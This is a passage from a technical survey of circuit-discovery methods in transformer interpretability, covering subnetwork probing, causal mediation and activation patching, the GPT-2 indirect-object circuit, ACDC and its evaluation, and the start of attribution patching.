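Cao and colleagues also state that the subnetwork probe has lower accuracy on random models, but the table only partly supports this. The subnetwork scored lower than the MLP in both named-entity comparisons and in dependency parsing with everything reset. Only one of these differences was large, at 22 points for named entities with everything reset. The subnetwork scored higher in the other three comparisons, one of them by only 0.22 points.

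In all six comparisons, however, the subnetwork probe showed a wider gap than the MLP between the real model and each damaged copy. For dependency parsing with the encoder reset, the gap was about 33 points, compared with 23 for the MLP. The subnetwork probe therefore distinguishes better between a trained model and a random one, mainly because it scores higher on the trained one. Raising the maximum penalty weight λ from 1 to 25 cut the named-entity score on the fully reset model from 30.83 to 3.41, but it also cut the score on the real model from 87.94 to 72.26, well below the MLP's.

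The model with a reset encoder scores high on part-of-speech tagging because many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the embeddings provide most of the answers without using context. This control is more informative for parsing, which depends on how words relate to each other.

Two other results suggest that the masks were finding structure that pre-training had put there. First, a probe with only 72 on-or-off gates, one for each weight matrix, still did well on part of speech and parsing. Second, the surviving weights in the pre-trained model lay in lower layers for part of speech, higher up for parsing, and higher still for named entities, the same order that earlier research had found by probing each layer separately. In the copy with a reset encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers.

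### From what a model contains to what it does

Subnetwork probing tests whether a model contains enough information to do a task, whereas a circuit is meant to explain something the model already does, including its mistakes. BERT doesn't produce parse trees, for example, so the subnetwork had no existing parsing behaviour to reproduce, and the output layer had to be trained for parsing.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) shows that a subnetwork can perform much better than the model that contains it. Kumon and Yanaka trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese and tested it on a sentence structure absent from its training data, in which a phrase such as "in the room" describes the indirect object. The whole model translated 47.0% of these sentences correctly. They then learned a mask over the model,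 using other sentences with the new structure, and the resulting subnetwork translated 91.4% correctly. They take this to mean that part of the model had already learned an algorithm for these sentences. Even if they are right, the subnetwork is a poor explanation of how the whole model behaves, because the whole model fails on more than half of the test sentences.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) adapted subnetwork probing for circuit discovery. They replaced masked activations with corrupted activations instead of zeros, removed the added output layer, and trained the mask to match the full model's output distribution. They also repeated the control with reset networks. Every method they tested matched the trained network better than the reset one, but subnetwork probing could still partly optimise its objective on reset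 networks, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. They concluded that subnetwork probing was somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

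## From deleting components to swapping their activations, 2020 to 2022

Pruning a model requires knowing which parts it can lose, but explaining a behaviour requires knowing which parts the model uses to produce it, even if others would take over when those parts were removed. It also requires knowing which information in those parts matters, and zeroing them can't show that. From 2020, researchers increasingly replaced a component's activation with its value on a second input, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. Any change in the output then comes from that difference.

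### Mediation: how much passes through a component

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues borrowed a method from causal inference. Suppose a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. If the aspirin also affects the disease, the drug affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated a change of prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the mediator.

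Their worked example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Two further experiments divide it up:

- For the direct effect, the prompt contains "man", but the chosen component keeps its value from "nurse".
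- For the indirect effect, the prompt still contains "nurse", but the component gets its value from "man".

The second experiment, activation patching, runs the same prompt with and without a swapped activation, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. If swapping one neuron's activation raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, an increase of 50%, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5.

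To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues swapped attention weights on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In GPT-2 small, swapping 10 heads had as large an effect as swapping all 144, partly because many of the other heads reduced the effect. The summed effects of swapping each head separately came within about 11% of the effect of swapping them all at once, so the heads seemed to act mostly independently. The heads behind the indirect-object task later turned out to interact much more.

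### Interchange: what a component represents

An indirect effect measures how much a component matters but not what information it holds. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used swaps to test for that information too. They first wrote down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, then matched each of the algorithm's variables to a location in the network.

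An interchange intervention can refute a hypothesis about what a network represents, as well as where it represents it. For example, a network that adds three numbers might add the first two at some location and then add the third. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), stores the activation at that location, and inserts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it holds only the first number, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

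Geiger and colleagues applied it to a BERT model that judged with 88% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. At each candidate location, they swapped activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. For the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases, the best match was in the fourth layer, at the position of a single adjective, but even there the hypothesis held for only some of the examples. Trained classifiers could predict the same relation from activations at nearly every location tested, so most of those locations contained the information without the model using it in the way the hypothesis required.

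Interchange interventions are more informative than indirect effects, but a person must first supply the algorithm to test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) generalised interchange interventions to variables spread across several parts of a network.

### Connections between heads

Both methods recompute everything after the swapped component, so neither shows which later component used the new value. Elhage and colleagues' account of the residual stream made it possible to study the connections between components directly. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives "virtual weights", which describe how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one writes.

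An attention head can affect a later head through the later head's queries, keys or values. For example, an induction head continues a repeated pattern, so after "A B … A" it predicts B. It depends on an earlier head that copies information about each token to the next position. The induction head uses this information in its keys to find the position after the earlier A, and copies the B it finds there. Deleting the earlier head would show that the induction head depends on it, but it would take an experiment on the keys to show that the effect passes through them.

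Elhage and colleagues also measured the effects of chains of heads by running a model repeatedly, freezing its attention patterns and inserting outputs saved from earlier runs. Their models had at most two layers and no MLP blocks.

### What to put in place of an activation

HISP and the early learned gates both treated removal as setting something to zero, but zero isn't neutral. If one coordinate of a head's output always lies between 4 and 6, later layers have never received a 0 there and may fail for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. Replacing the coordinate with its mean, say 5, would be safer. But if the coordinate is always either −1 or 1, its mean is 0, which also never occurs.

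Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues raise this objection and two others in an appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, their 2022 write-up of a method for testing interpretability hypotheses. One of the other two is that an unnatural value can push the output in an arbitrary direction. Suppose a model gives larger answers when an irrelevant module is set to its mean. Ablating the module then increases the error on data where the model already guesses too high, which makes the module look useful, but reduces the error on data where the model guesses too low.

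The other objection is that zeroing one module can cause another to take over. If module A is active only when module B outputs zero, zeroing B activates A. Performance barely falls, so B looks irrelevant. Chan and colleagues therefore preferred resampling, which replaces a component's activation with its value on a randomly chosen input.

Resampling can insert false information, such as the name from another sentence, as well as delete information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing. To minimize it, they trained a constant replacement that does the least possible damage. On the indirect-object task, the median component's loss under this optimal ablation was 33% of its loss under mean ablation, 18% of its loss under resampling and 11% of its loss under zero ablation, so by this measure resampling is worse than mean ablation.

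The disagreement is partly about the experiment's purpose. Chan and colleagues wanted to test the claim that a component doesn't matter, and if it doesn't, a false value should do no harm. Li and Janson wanted to measure how much a component's information contributes, and false information distorts that measurement.

A matched corrupted prompt reduces the problem because most of its tokens are the same, so the inserted value fits better with the rest of the computation. The median loss under optimal ablation was 89% of the loss with matched prompts, so little of the damage seems to come from spoofing. But someone has to design the prompts for each task, and Li and Janson point out that some behaviours may have no suitable pair. The inserted value also depends on the original sentence, so it may contain useful information. Which value to insert remains an open question. *How Much Do Circuits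 Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, acknowledges that zero is arbitrary, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation.

### Tracing the indirect-object circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues combined these ideas to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary. They worked backwards from the output, at each stage looking for the heads that directly affected the ones they had already found.

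Their main tool was path patching, which isolates the connection from one head to another. It compares the original sentence with one that has three unrelated names. To test whether head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) affects the query of head 9.9, it works as follows:

1. Run both sentences and store their activations.
2. Run the original again, holding every head at its stored output except 8.6, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. Recompute the MLP blocks, and record the query that 9.9 would now form.
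3. Run the original once more with only that query replaced, and let everything after it recompute.

The drop in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs, measures how important the connection is. Because step 2 freezes the other heads, head 8.6 can't act through them. It can still act through MLP blocks, so a "direct" connection may combine several edges of the full graph. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned the technique into a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located.

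To remove heads altogether, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's activation with its mean over sentences that used the same template but three different names. A mean over ordinary task sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task.

They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
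| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repetition by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
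| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names once the name movers are gone |

Path patching only located the heads, and Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to work out their roles. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

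"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the S-inhibition heads with sentences that changed either the repeated name or its position. Position mattered more. The logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one was roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is defined the same way for the name signal. With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred the repeated name, "John".

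### Backup and negative heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they removed all three known name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. A method that keeps only the components a model can't do without could therefore discard the heads that normally supply the answer.

They suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for this compensation, though it may have played a part in GPT-2.

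The negative heads were also unexpected, since they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that both heads reduce the score of words that the model is already predicting. They also compensate for each other. If the earlier head is removed, the word keeps its high score, and the later head suppresses it more strongly.

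### Three tests of the circuit

The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, but a circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of the mechanism. If a model has two identical subcircuits and needs only one, either of them alone is faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. For a set of heads K inside the circuit C, they remove K from both the circuit and the full model M, and compare the average logit differences F:

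|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should score about the same as the full model when any set of the circuit's heads is disabled in both. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tested random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets chosen by a greedy search for the largest difference in score. The random sets and whole classes gave small differences, but the greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

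The third test, minimality, requires that removing each head change the logit difference once some other set of heads has been removed. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing head 8.10 cut the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For two of the backup heads, the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's logit difference. All 26 heads passed, but the test is lenient because the experimenters could pick a favourable set for each head. It also counts increases, such as the rise from 1.91 to 2.11 when name mover 9.6 was removed after the other two name movers.

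A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness wasn't enough. It had 13 heads and omitted all the backup and negative ones, yet its score was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. Omitting negative heads raises the score and omitting backup heads lowers it, so the two errors probably cancelled. Tests using random sets of heads and whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but under the greedy search both circuits did about equally badly.

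The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while mentioning "John" again lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this without the circuit.

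### What automation inherited

Later algorithms reused three things from this work: matched inputs as a source of replacement values, edges as units that can be cut, and a few worked-out circuits for comparing results. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe the manual workflow as choosing a task, dataset and metric, then choosing the units, then patching to find which units matter. Conmy and colleagues automated only the last step.

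That step required a lot of computation. Testing all 144 heads against a single target on 200 sentence pairs takes at least 28,800 runs of the model, and the tests must be repeated for each newly found class of heads. The step also depended on judgement throughout. Wang and colleagues decided which effects were large enough to pursue and whether to follow queries, keys or values, and they named the classes partly from their attention patterns. They describe their choice of eight backup heads, with a cut-off at a 2% effect, as arbitrary, and they skipped some checks for lack of time.

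They also left every MLP block in place. Removing most of these blocks one at a time did little harm, but removing all except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task without MLP computations that the circuit doesn't explain.

Later searches have mostly supported the main classes of heads while adding to them. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports significant but imperfect agreement with the original analysis and identifies some relevant heads outside it. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) recovered the main classes from learned features, but found subtle differences between sentences that mention Mary first and those that mention John first, which the original circuit doesn't distinguish. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* still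 starts from the 2022 heads, then tests additions and removals. If an algorithm selects a head that isn't among the 26, comparing it with the circuit from Wang and colleagues can't show whether the algorithm made a mistake or found something they missed.

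## ACDC: automated edge removal, 2023

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues observed that researchers had found several circuits by hand using the same three steps: choosing a behaviour and a metric, choosing the units, and using patching to remove the connections that the behaviour doesn't need. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates only the third step. A person still has to choose the behaviour, metric and units, and then work out what the remaining components do.

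### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC needs a graph of the model, a set of clean prompts, a matched set of corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. It runs the model once on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation. The circuit H starts out as the full graph G. ACDC then visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input, and tests each edge that enters a node:

1. Replace the value on that edge with its stored corrupted value, leaving all earlier removals in place.
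2. Run the clean prompts and measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

In symbols, ACDC removes the edge if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence averaged over the prompts. For one prompt, D is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is the probability that the full model gives the token and q is the circuit's. If the model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, while the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25), or about 0.23. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

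Consider a small model with an input, a head A in the first layer, a head B in the second, and an output. Leaving out the input's direct edge to the output, it has five edges. With τ set to 0.05, a run might go like this:

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without it | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Remove |
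| A → B | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Keep |
| input → B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Remove |
| input → A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Keep |

The circuit is the chain input → A → B → output, and its divergence from the full model is 0.05. The threshold limits the loss from each removal but not the total, so thousands of small losses can add up. Working backwards from the output also removes dead ends. If ACDC had removed both edges out of A, nothing entering A could affect the output, so ACDC would remove the edge from the input to A too.

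### Cost, threshold and order

Each test takes about one forward pass over the prompts. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran ACDC on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small and counted between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour. That is fewer than the model's 32,491 edges, probably because the search can skip nodes it has already disconnected. The tests have to run in sequence because each one uses the circuit left by earlier removals (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026). *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) identifies the number of edges as the limit on scaling ACDC to larger models.

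Conmy and colleagues completed one run on the indirect-object task in 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, after simplifying the graph by giving each head a single input. In the larger graph, runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

The size of the circuit depends on the threshold τ. In that 8-minute run, τ was 0.0575 and the circuit had nine heads, all among the 26 that people had found by hand. With τ at 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges, some from heads that the hand analysis had left out. There is no general rule for setting τ. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values on each of their models and considered only those for which no other value gave both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence. Moving to the next value up or down still changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three.

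When either of two heads is enough to produce the model's output, ACDC keeps only the one it tests last. Removing the first does no harm, but the second is then essential. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer to show this. Two heads send values x and y to an MLP block that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 if neither does. When both heads output 1, a complete circuit should include both, but ACDC found only one. HISP found neither, because the gradient is zero in that case. Subnetwork probing found one head and added several unnecessary nodes.

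By default, ACDC tests edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads first. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the order of the heads. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tested the effect of order more systematically on the indirect-object task, changing only the order of heads within each layer. The resulting circuits differed substantially even with the same threshold.

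### Rebuilding HISP and subnetwork probing

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with HISP and subnetwork probing. Neither older method was designed to reproduce the model's own output, so both needed changes.

For HISP, they replaced the loss with the metric F that ACDC was using, and the zeros with corrupted activations. The importance of a component C became

I_C = average of |(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x)|

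where x is the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Suppose a head outputs (2, −1) on the clean prompt and (1, −1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.3, 0.5). The original formula multiplies the whole output by the gradient and gives 0.1. The new one uses only the difference, (1, 0), and gives 0.3. The second coordinate is the same on both prompts, so it no longer counts. They also scored each head's query, key and value separately, and included MLP blocks, which the original method always kept.

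For subnetwork probing, they dropped the output layer and trained the mask on the same metric as ACDC. Instead of scaling weights, each mask value z now blended two activations:

z × clean activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation

After training, they rounded each z to 0 or 1, so that the result was an actual subgraph.

Both methods select nodes, while ACDC selects edges. To compare them, Conmy and colleagues treated every edge between two selected nodes as if the node methods had selected it. The node methods therefore get credit for correct edges they didn't select and are penalized for incorrect ones.

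### ROC curves and AUC

The comparison treated circuits that people had already worked out as answer keys. The true-positive rate is the share of a key's edges that the method found, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it included. The key for the indirect-object task has 1,041 edges, which leaves 31,450 outside it. A circuit of 1,000 edges that includes 800 of the key's edges has a true-positive rate of 800/1,041, or 77%, and a false-positive rate of 200/31,450, or 0.6%.

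A stricter threshold lowers both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting the first against the second for every setting gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the method in one number. An AUC of 1 means that some setting recovers the key perfectly, and random guessing gives about 0.5. Conmy and colleagues pessimistically assumed no improvement between one plotted point and the next, so a method that returns only a few distinct circuits can score well below 0.5 without being worse than chance.

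AUC can be high even when most of the selected edges are wrong, because the key contains only a small fraction of the graph's edges. On this task, a false-positive rate of 5% means about 1,570 wrong edges, which is more than the total number of edges in the key. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, a graph-learning method had an AUC similar to ACDC's but recovered fewer correct edges when circuits were limited to the size of the key.

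### The 2023 comparison

On the indirect-object task, the best method depended on what the circuit had to match and what replaced the removed values:

| Replacement | Metric | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted activation | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Corrupted activation | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| Zero | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.486 |
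| Zero | Logit difference | 0.447 | 0.836 | 0.393 |

ACDC scored highest in the setting that its designers recommend and below HISP in the other three. It kept its lead in the first row when Conmy and colleagues scored nodes instead of edges, with 0.880 against 0.842 for subnetwork probing and 0.668 for HISP.

Conmy et al. also tested ACDC on two more language tasks. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with two digits above 17. In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLP blocks fills in the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC scored highest on both tasks, with 0.853 on Greater-Than and 0.982 on docstrings. With each task's own metric instead of KL divergence, ACDC still scored highest on docstrings but fell to 0.461 on Greater-Than, where subnetwork probing scored 0.812.

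Logit difference works badly as a removal test because it has no upper limit. With this metric, ACDC removes an edge if doing so lowers the score by less than τ, so it also removes any edge whose removal raises the score. It therefore discards heads that lower the model's logit difference, and the circuit can end up scoring higher than the full model. Some small circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. KL divergence penalises departures from the full model's output in either direction.

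Conmy and colleagues also tried requiring the circuit to match the model's logit difference. In one run of an early version, the circuit's value swung between 1.5 and 5.0, sometimes above the model's and sometimes below it. When it was above, removing a useful component brought it closer to the model's, so ACDC removed components that it would have kept a few steps earlier or later.

Atkinson and Prakash call ACDC's results relatively poor, with an overall AUC of 0.596 compared with 0.692 for subnetwork probing. The averages are different for the edge-level figures in the ACDC paper's own tables, which also cover two compiled programs. With corrupted activations, and KL divergence wherever it applies, the averages over five tasks are 0.72 for ACDC, 0.71 for HISP and 0.66 for subnetwork probing. With task metrics throughout, they are 0.58, 0.72 and 0.64. ACDC has no clear overall advantage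 in either case. Atkinson and Prakash think its real contribution was the idea that an algorithm can find circuits and that known circuits can be used to test it.

### Greater-Than and the compiled programs

The best-known result from the paper is a single run on Greater-Than, in which ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its types of component. But the hand-found circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so the run missed most of it. The run used the difference in probability between right and wrong completions as its metric, and ACDC's AUC on this task with that metric was 0.461. One setting can give a good result even when the AUC is poor, but a researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to help find that setting.

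The correct circuits in trained models are uncertain, so Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on transformers whose circuits are known exactly. They built these with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of items so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list. When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly, with 10 and 15 edges respectively. With corrupted activations, its AUC was 0.679 on the fraction task and 0.200 on list reversal. The main text includes list reversal among the tasks that ACDC won, but the table gives HISP a higher AUC of 0.577 on that task with corrupted activations.

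Zeros therefore worked better for compiled programs but worse for language tasks. The corrupted inputs for the programs also needed scrambled positions. Otherwise, a component that depends only on an item's position has the same value on both inputs, and ACDC cuts it as irrelevant. Perfect recovery on these programs shows that the algorithm works when each part has one function, but it is weaker evidence about trained models, where several heads can perform the same function.

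Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that did not require a known correct circuit. They applied the methods to a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, and compared the divergence of circuits of different sizes. ACDC was slightly ahead for circuits of more than 20 edges. As a control, they reset the network by shuffling the model's query, key and value matrices. HISP with zeros and subnetwork probing could still partly optimise their objectives on the reset network, but ACDC showed no such tendency.

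### Missing heads and unreliable keys

ACDC tends to miss the negative heads, which lower the score of the right answer. On the indirect-object task, it did not find them at any threshold when it used logit difference. When it used KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, where it also included many heads that the original analysis had not documented. These extra heads count as errors in the AUC, but some may belong to the mechanism.

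The circuits used as answer keys are doubtful in other ways too. Researchers had described the indirect-object circuit as classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to decide which edges that implied. They connected every head in one class to every head in the next. This turned 26 heads into 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually. The resulting circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

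The docstring key is worse, because the researchers who found that circuit had tested its heads but only guessed at its edges, having no software for cutting edges. ACDC produced a very similar circuit, with 34 edges to the key's 37. The mean logit difference was 0.48 for the full model and 0.58 for a larger ACDC circuit with 258 edges, but −1.6 for the key and −1.7 for the 34-edge circuit. On average, these last two gave the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, so an AUC of 0.982 on this task measures agreement with a circuit that can't do it.

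In the docstring analysis, ACDC included a head that the original researchers had later added to improve performance, and showed for the first time where that head connects to the others. It couldn't separate two functions that another head performs at different positions in the text, because each edge stood for all positions at once. When Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small predicts "he" or "she", they gave key positions their own nodes. This revealed an unexpected role for an MLP block at the word "is", and they confirmed parts of the pathway in ordinary runs of the model.

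### Different circuits for the same computation

Since order and small losses can determine which edges survive, two ACDC circuits may differ even if the model does the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, so the right continuation is the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions, with new words each time, on each of five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten each.

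The circuits looked specialised, since those for rarer words were larger in four of the five models and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. But the circuits also varied a lot between repeated runs. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three runs. Still, a circuit from one run did about as well on another run's test prompts as on its own.

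Bayat Makou and colleagues then took edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition and added them to the core that all five conditions shared. If the edges were specific to rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by an average of 76 percentage points in their own condition and 73 in the others, so most of the improvement was general.

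The likely cause is the same as in the two-head example. When several routes can carry the same information, ACDC has to keep one, and small differences between prompts determine which. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In these models, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule.

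A single ACDC run is therefore weak evidence of which edges a model uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running it at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuits.

The 85-point gain from keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes was in the shared core of the largest model, which was about 12% accurate with only its own edges and about 97% accurate with the extra ones. Complete ACDC circuits in that model were already accurate. Researchers who evaluate whole nodes could mistake an incomplete set of edges like the core's for a faithful circuit.

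ACDC is unstable, but testing edges directly gives it an advantage over methods that rank them by gradient. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, a 2024 gradient method, kept 2–15%. EAP-IG scores each edge independently, so the highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working path.

### Faster tests and a learned search

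Most later work reduced the computation needed by estimating the effects of edges from gradients. Syed and colleagues reported in 2023 that this approach matched known circuits better than ACDC did. Researchers on two other projects kept ACDC's direct tests and tried to make the search more efficient.

In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the resources each forward pass needs by storing most numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout the model ruins the search, cutting ACDC's AUC on the indirect-object task from 0.98 to 0.53. In the 8-bit format they consider, differences smaller than 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) can round to zero, and the effect of one edge is often smaller than that. Adding a small number to a much larger one can also erase the small one.

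PAHQ keeps the head at the start of the tested edge at 32 bits, the other heads at 8 and the remaining components at 16. ACDC tests edges in a known order, so the program can load a head's precise weights while the low-precision computation is still running. On GPT-2 small, PAHQ shortened a run from 99 minutes to 21 and cut memory use from 6.23 to 4.24 gigabytes, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.98 for ordinary ACDC. ACDC's AUC in the 2023 paper was 0.869, so AUC figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

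The number of tests stays the same. Because the number of edges grows with roughly the square of the number of nodes, a search that is five times faster can handle only about 2.2 times as many nodes in the same time, even if each pass takes no longer. Wang, Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have little theory to explain why the low-precision layers that follow preserve the precise signal.

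ACDC starts from scratch for every behaviour, so experience with one circuit doesn't help with the next. Khadka's MechRL tries to learn the search by training a single policy with reinforcement learning. For each behaviour, the policy starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step, it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. One forward pass measures the effect of the whole cut. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

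Khadka trained the policy on twelve variants of the indirect-object, Greater-Than and docstring tasks, then applied it unchanged to seven other behaviours. On a simple syllogism, it returned 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.83, where 1 means the circuit's output matches the model's exactly. After brief further training on that behaviour, it returned 290 edges with a faithfulness of 0.92, while ACDC reached 0.93 with only 108 edges.

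ACDC found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. On the tenth, recalling capital cities, ACDC's best circuit reached only 0.72. The policy used about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, against an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it had taken around 600,000. It would have to be reused on about a hundred behaviours before it saved forward passes overall. The further training that gives its smallest circuits adds about 40,000 passes each time, more than ACDC used on any behaviour.

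## Attribution patching and edge attribution patching, 2023

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of all these tests in three passes through the model. Nanda's 2023 blog post *Attribution Patching* presented it as a quick way to find components worth testing exactly. Later that year, Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the method to every edge in the graph and keeps the edges with the largest estimates. EAP is still a common baseline, and *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with EAP and its successors.

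### A first-order estimate

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted one. Activation patching swaps a for a′ and measures the change in a metric m, such as the logit difference. For a given prompt, m is then a function of that one activation. A Taylor series around the clean value gives

m(a′) = m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇m(a) + higher-order terms

where ∇m(a) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation. Attribution patching drops the higher-order terms, which leaves

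estimated change = (a′ − a) · ∇m(a)

Suppose a head outputs (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.3). The difference between the outputs is (−1, 2), so patching the head should change the logit difference by about −1 × 0.4 + 2 × (−0.3) = −1.0.

One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda compares this with patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which would take about 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much computation.

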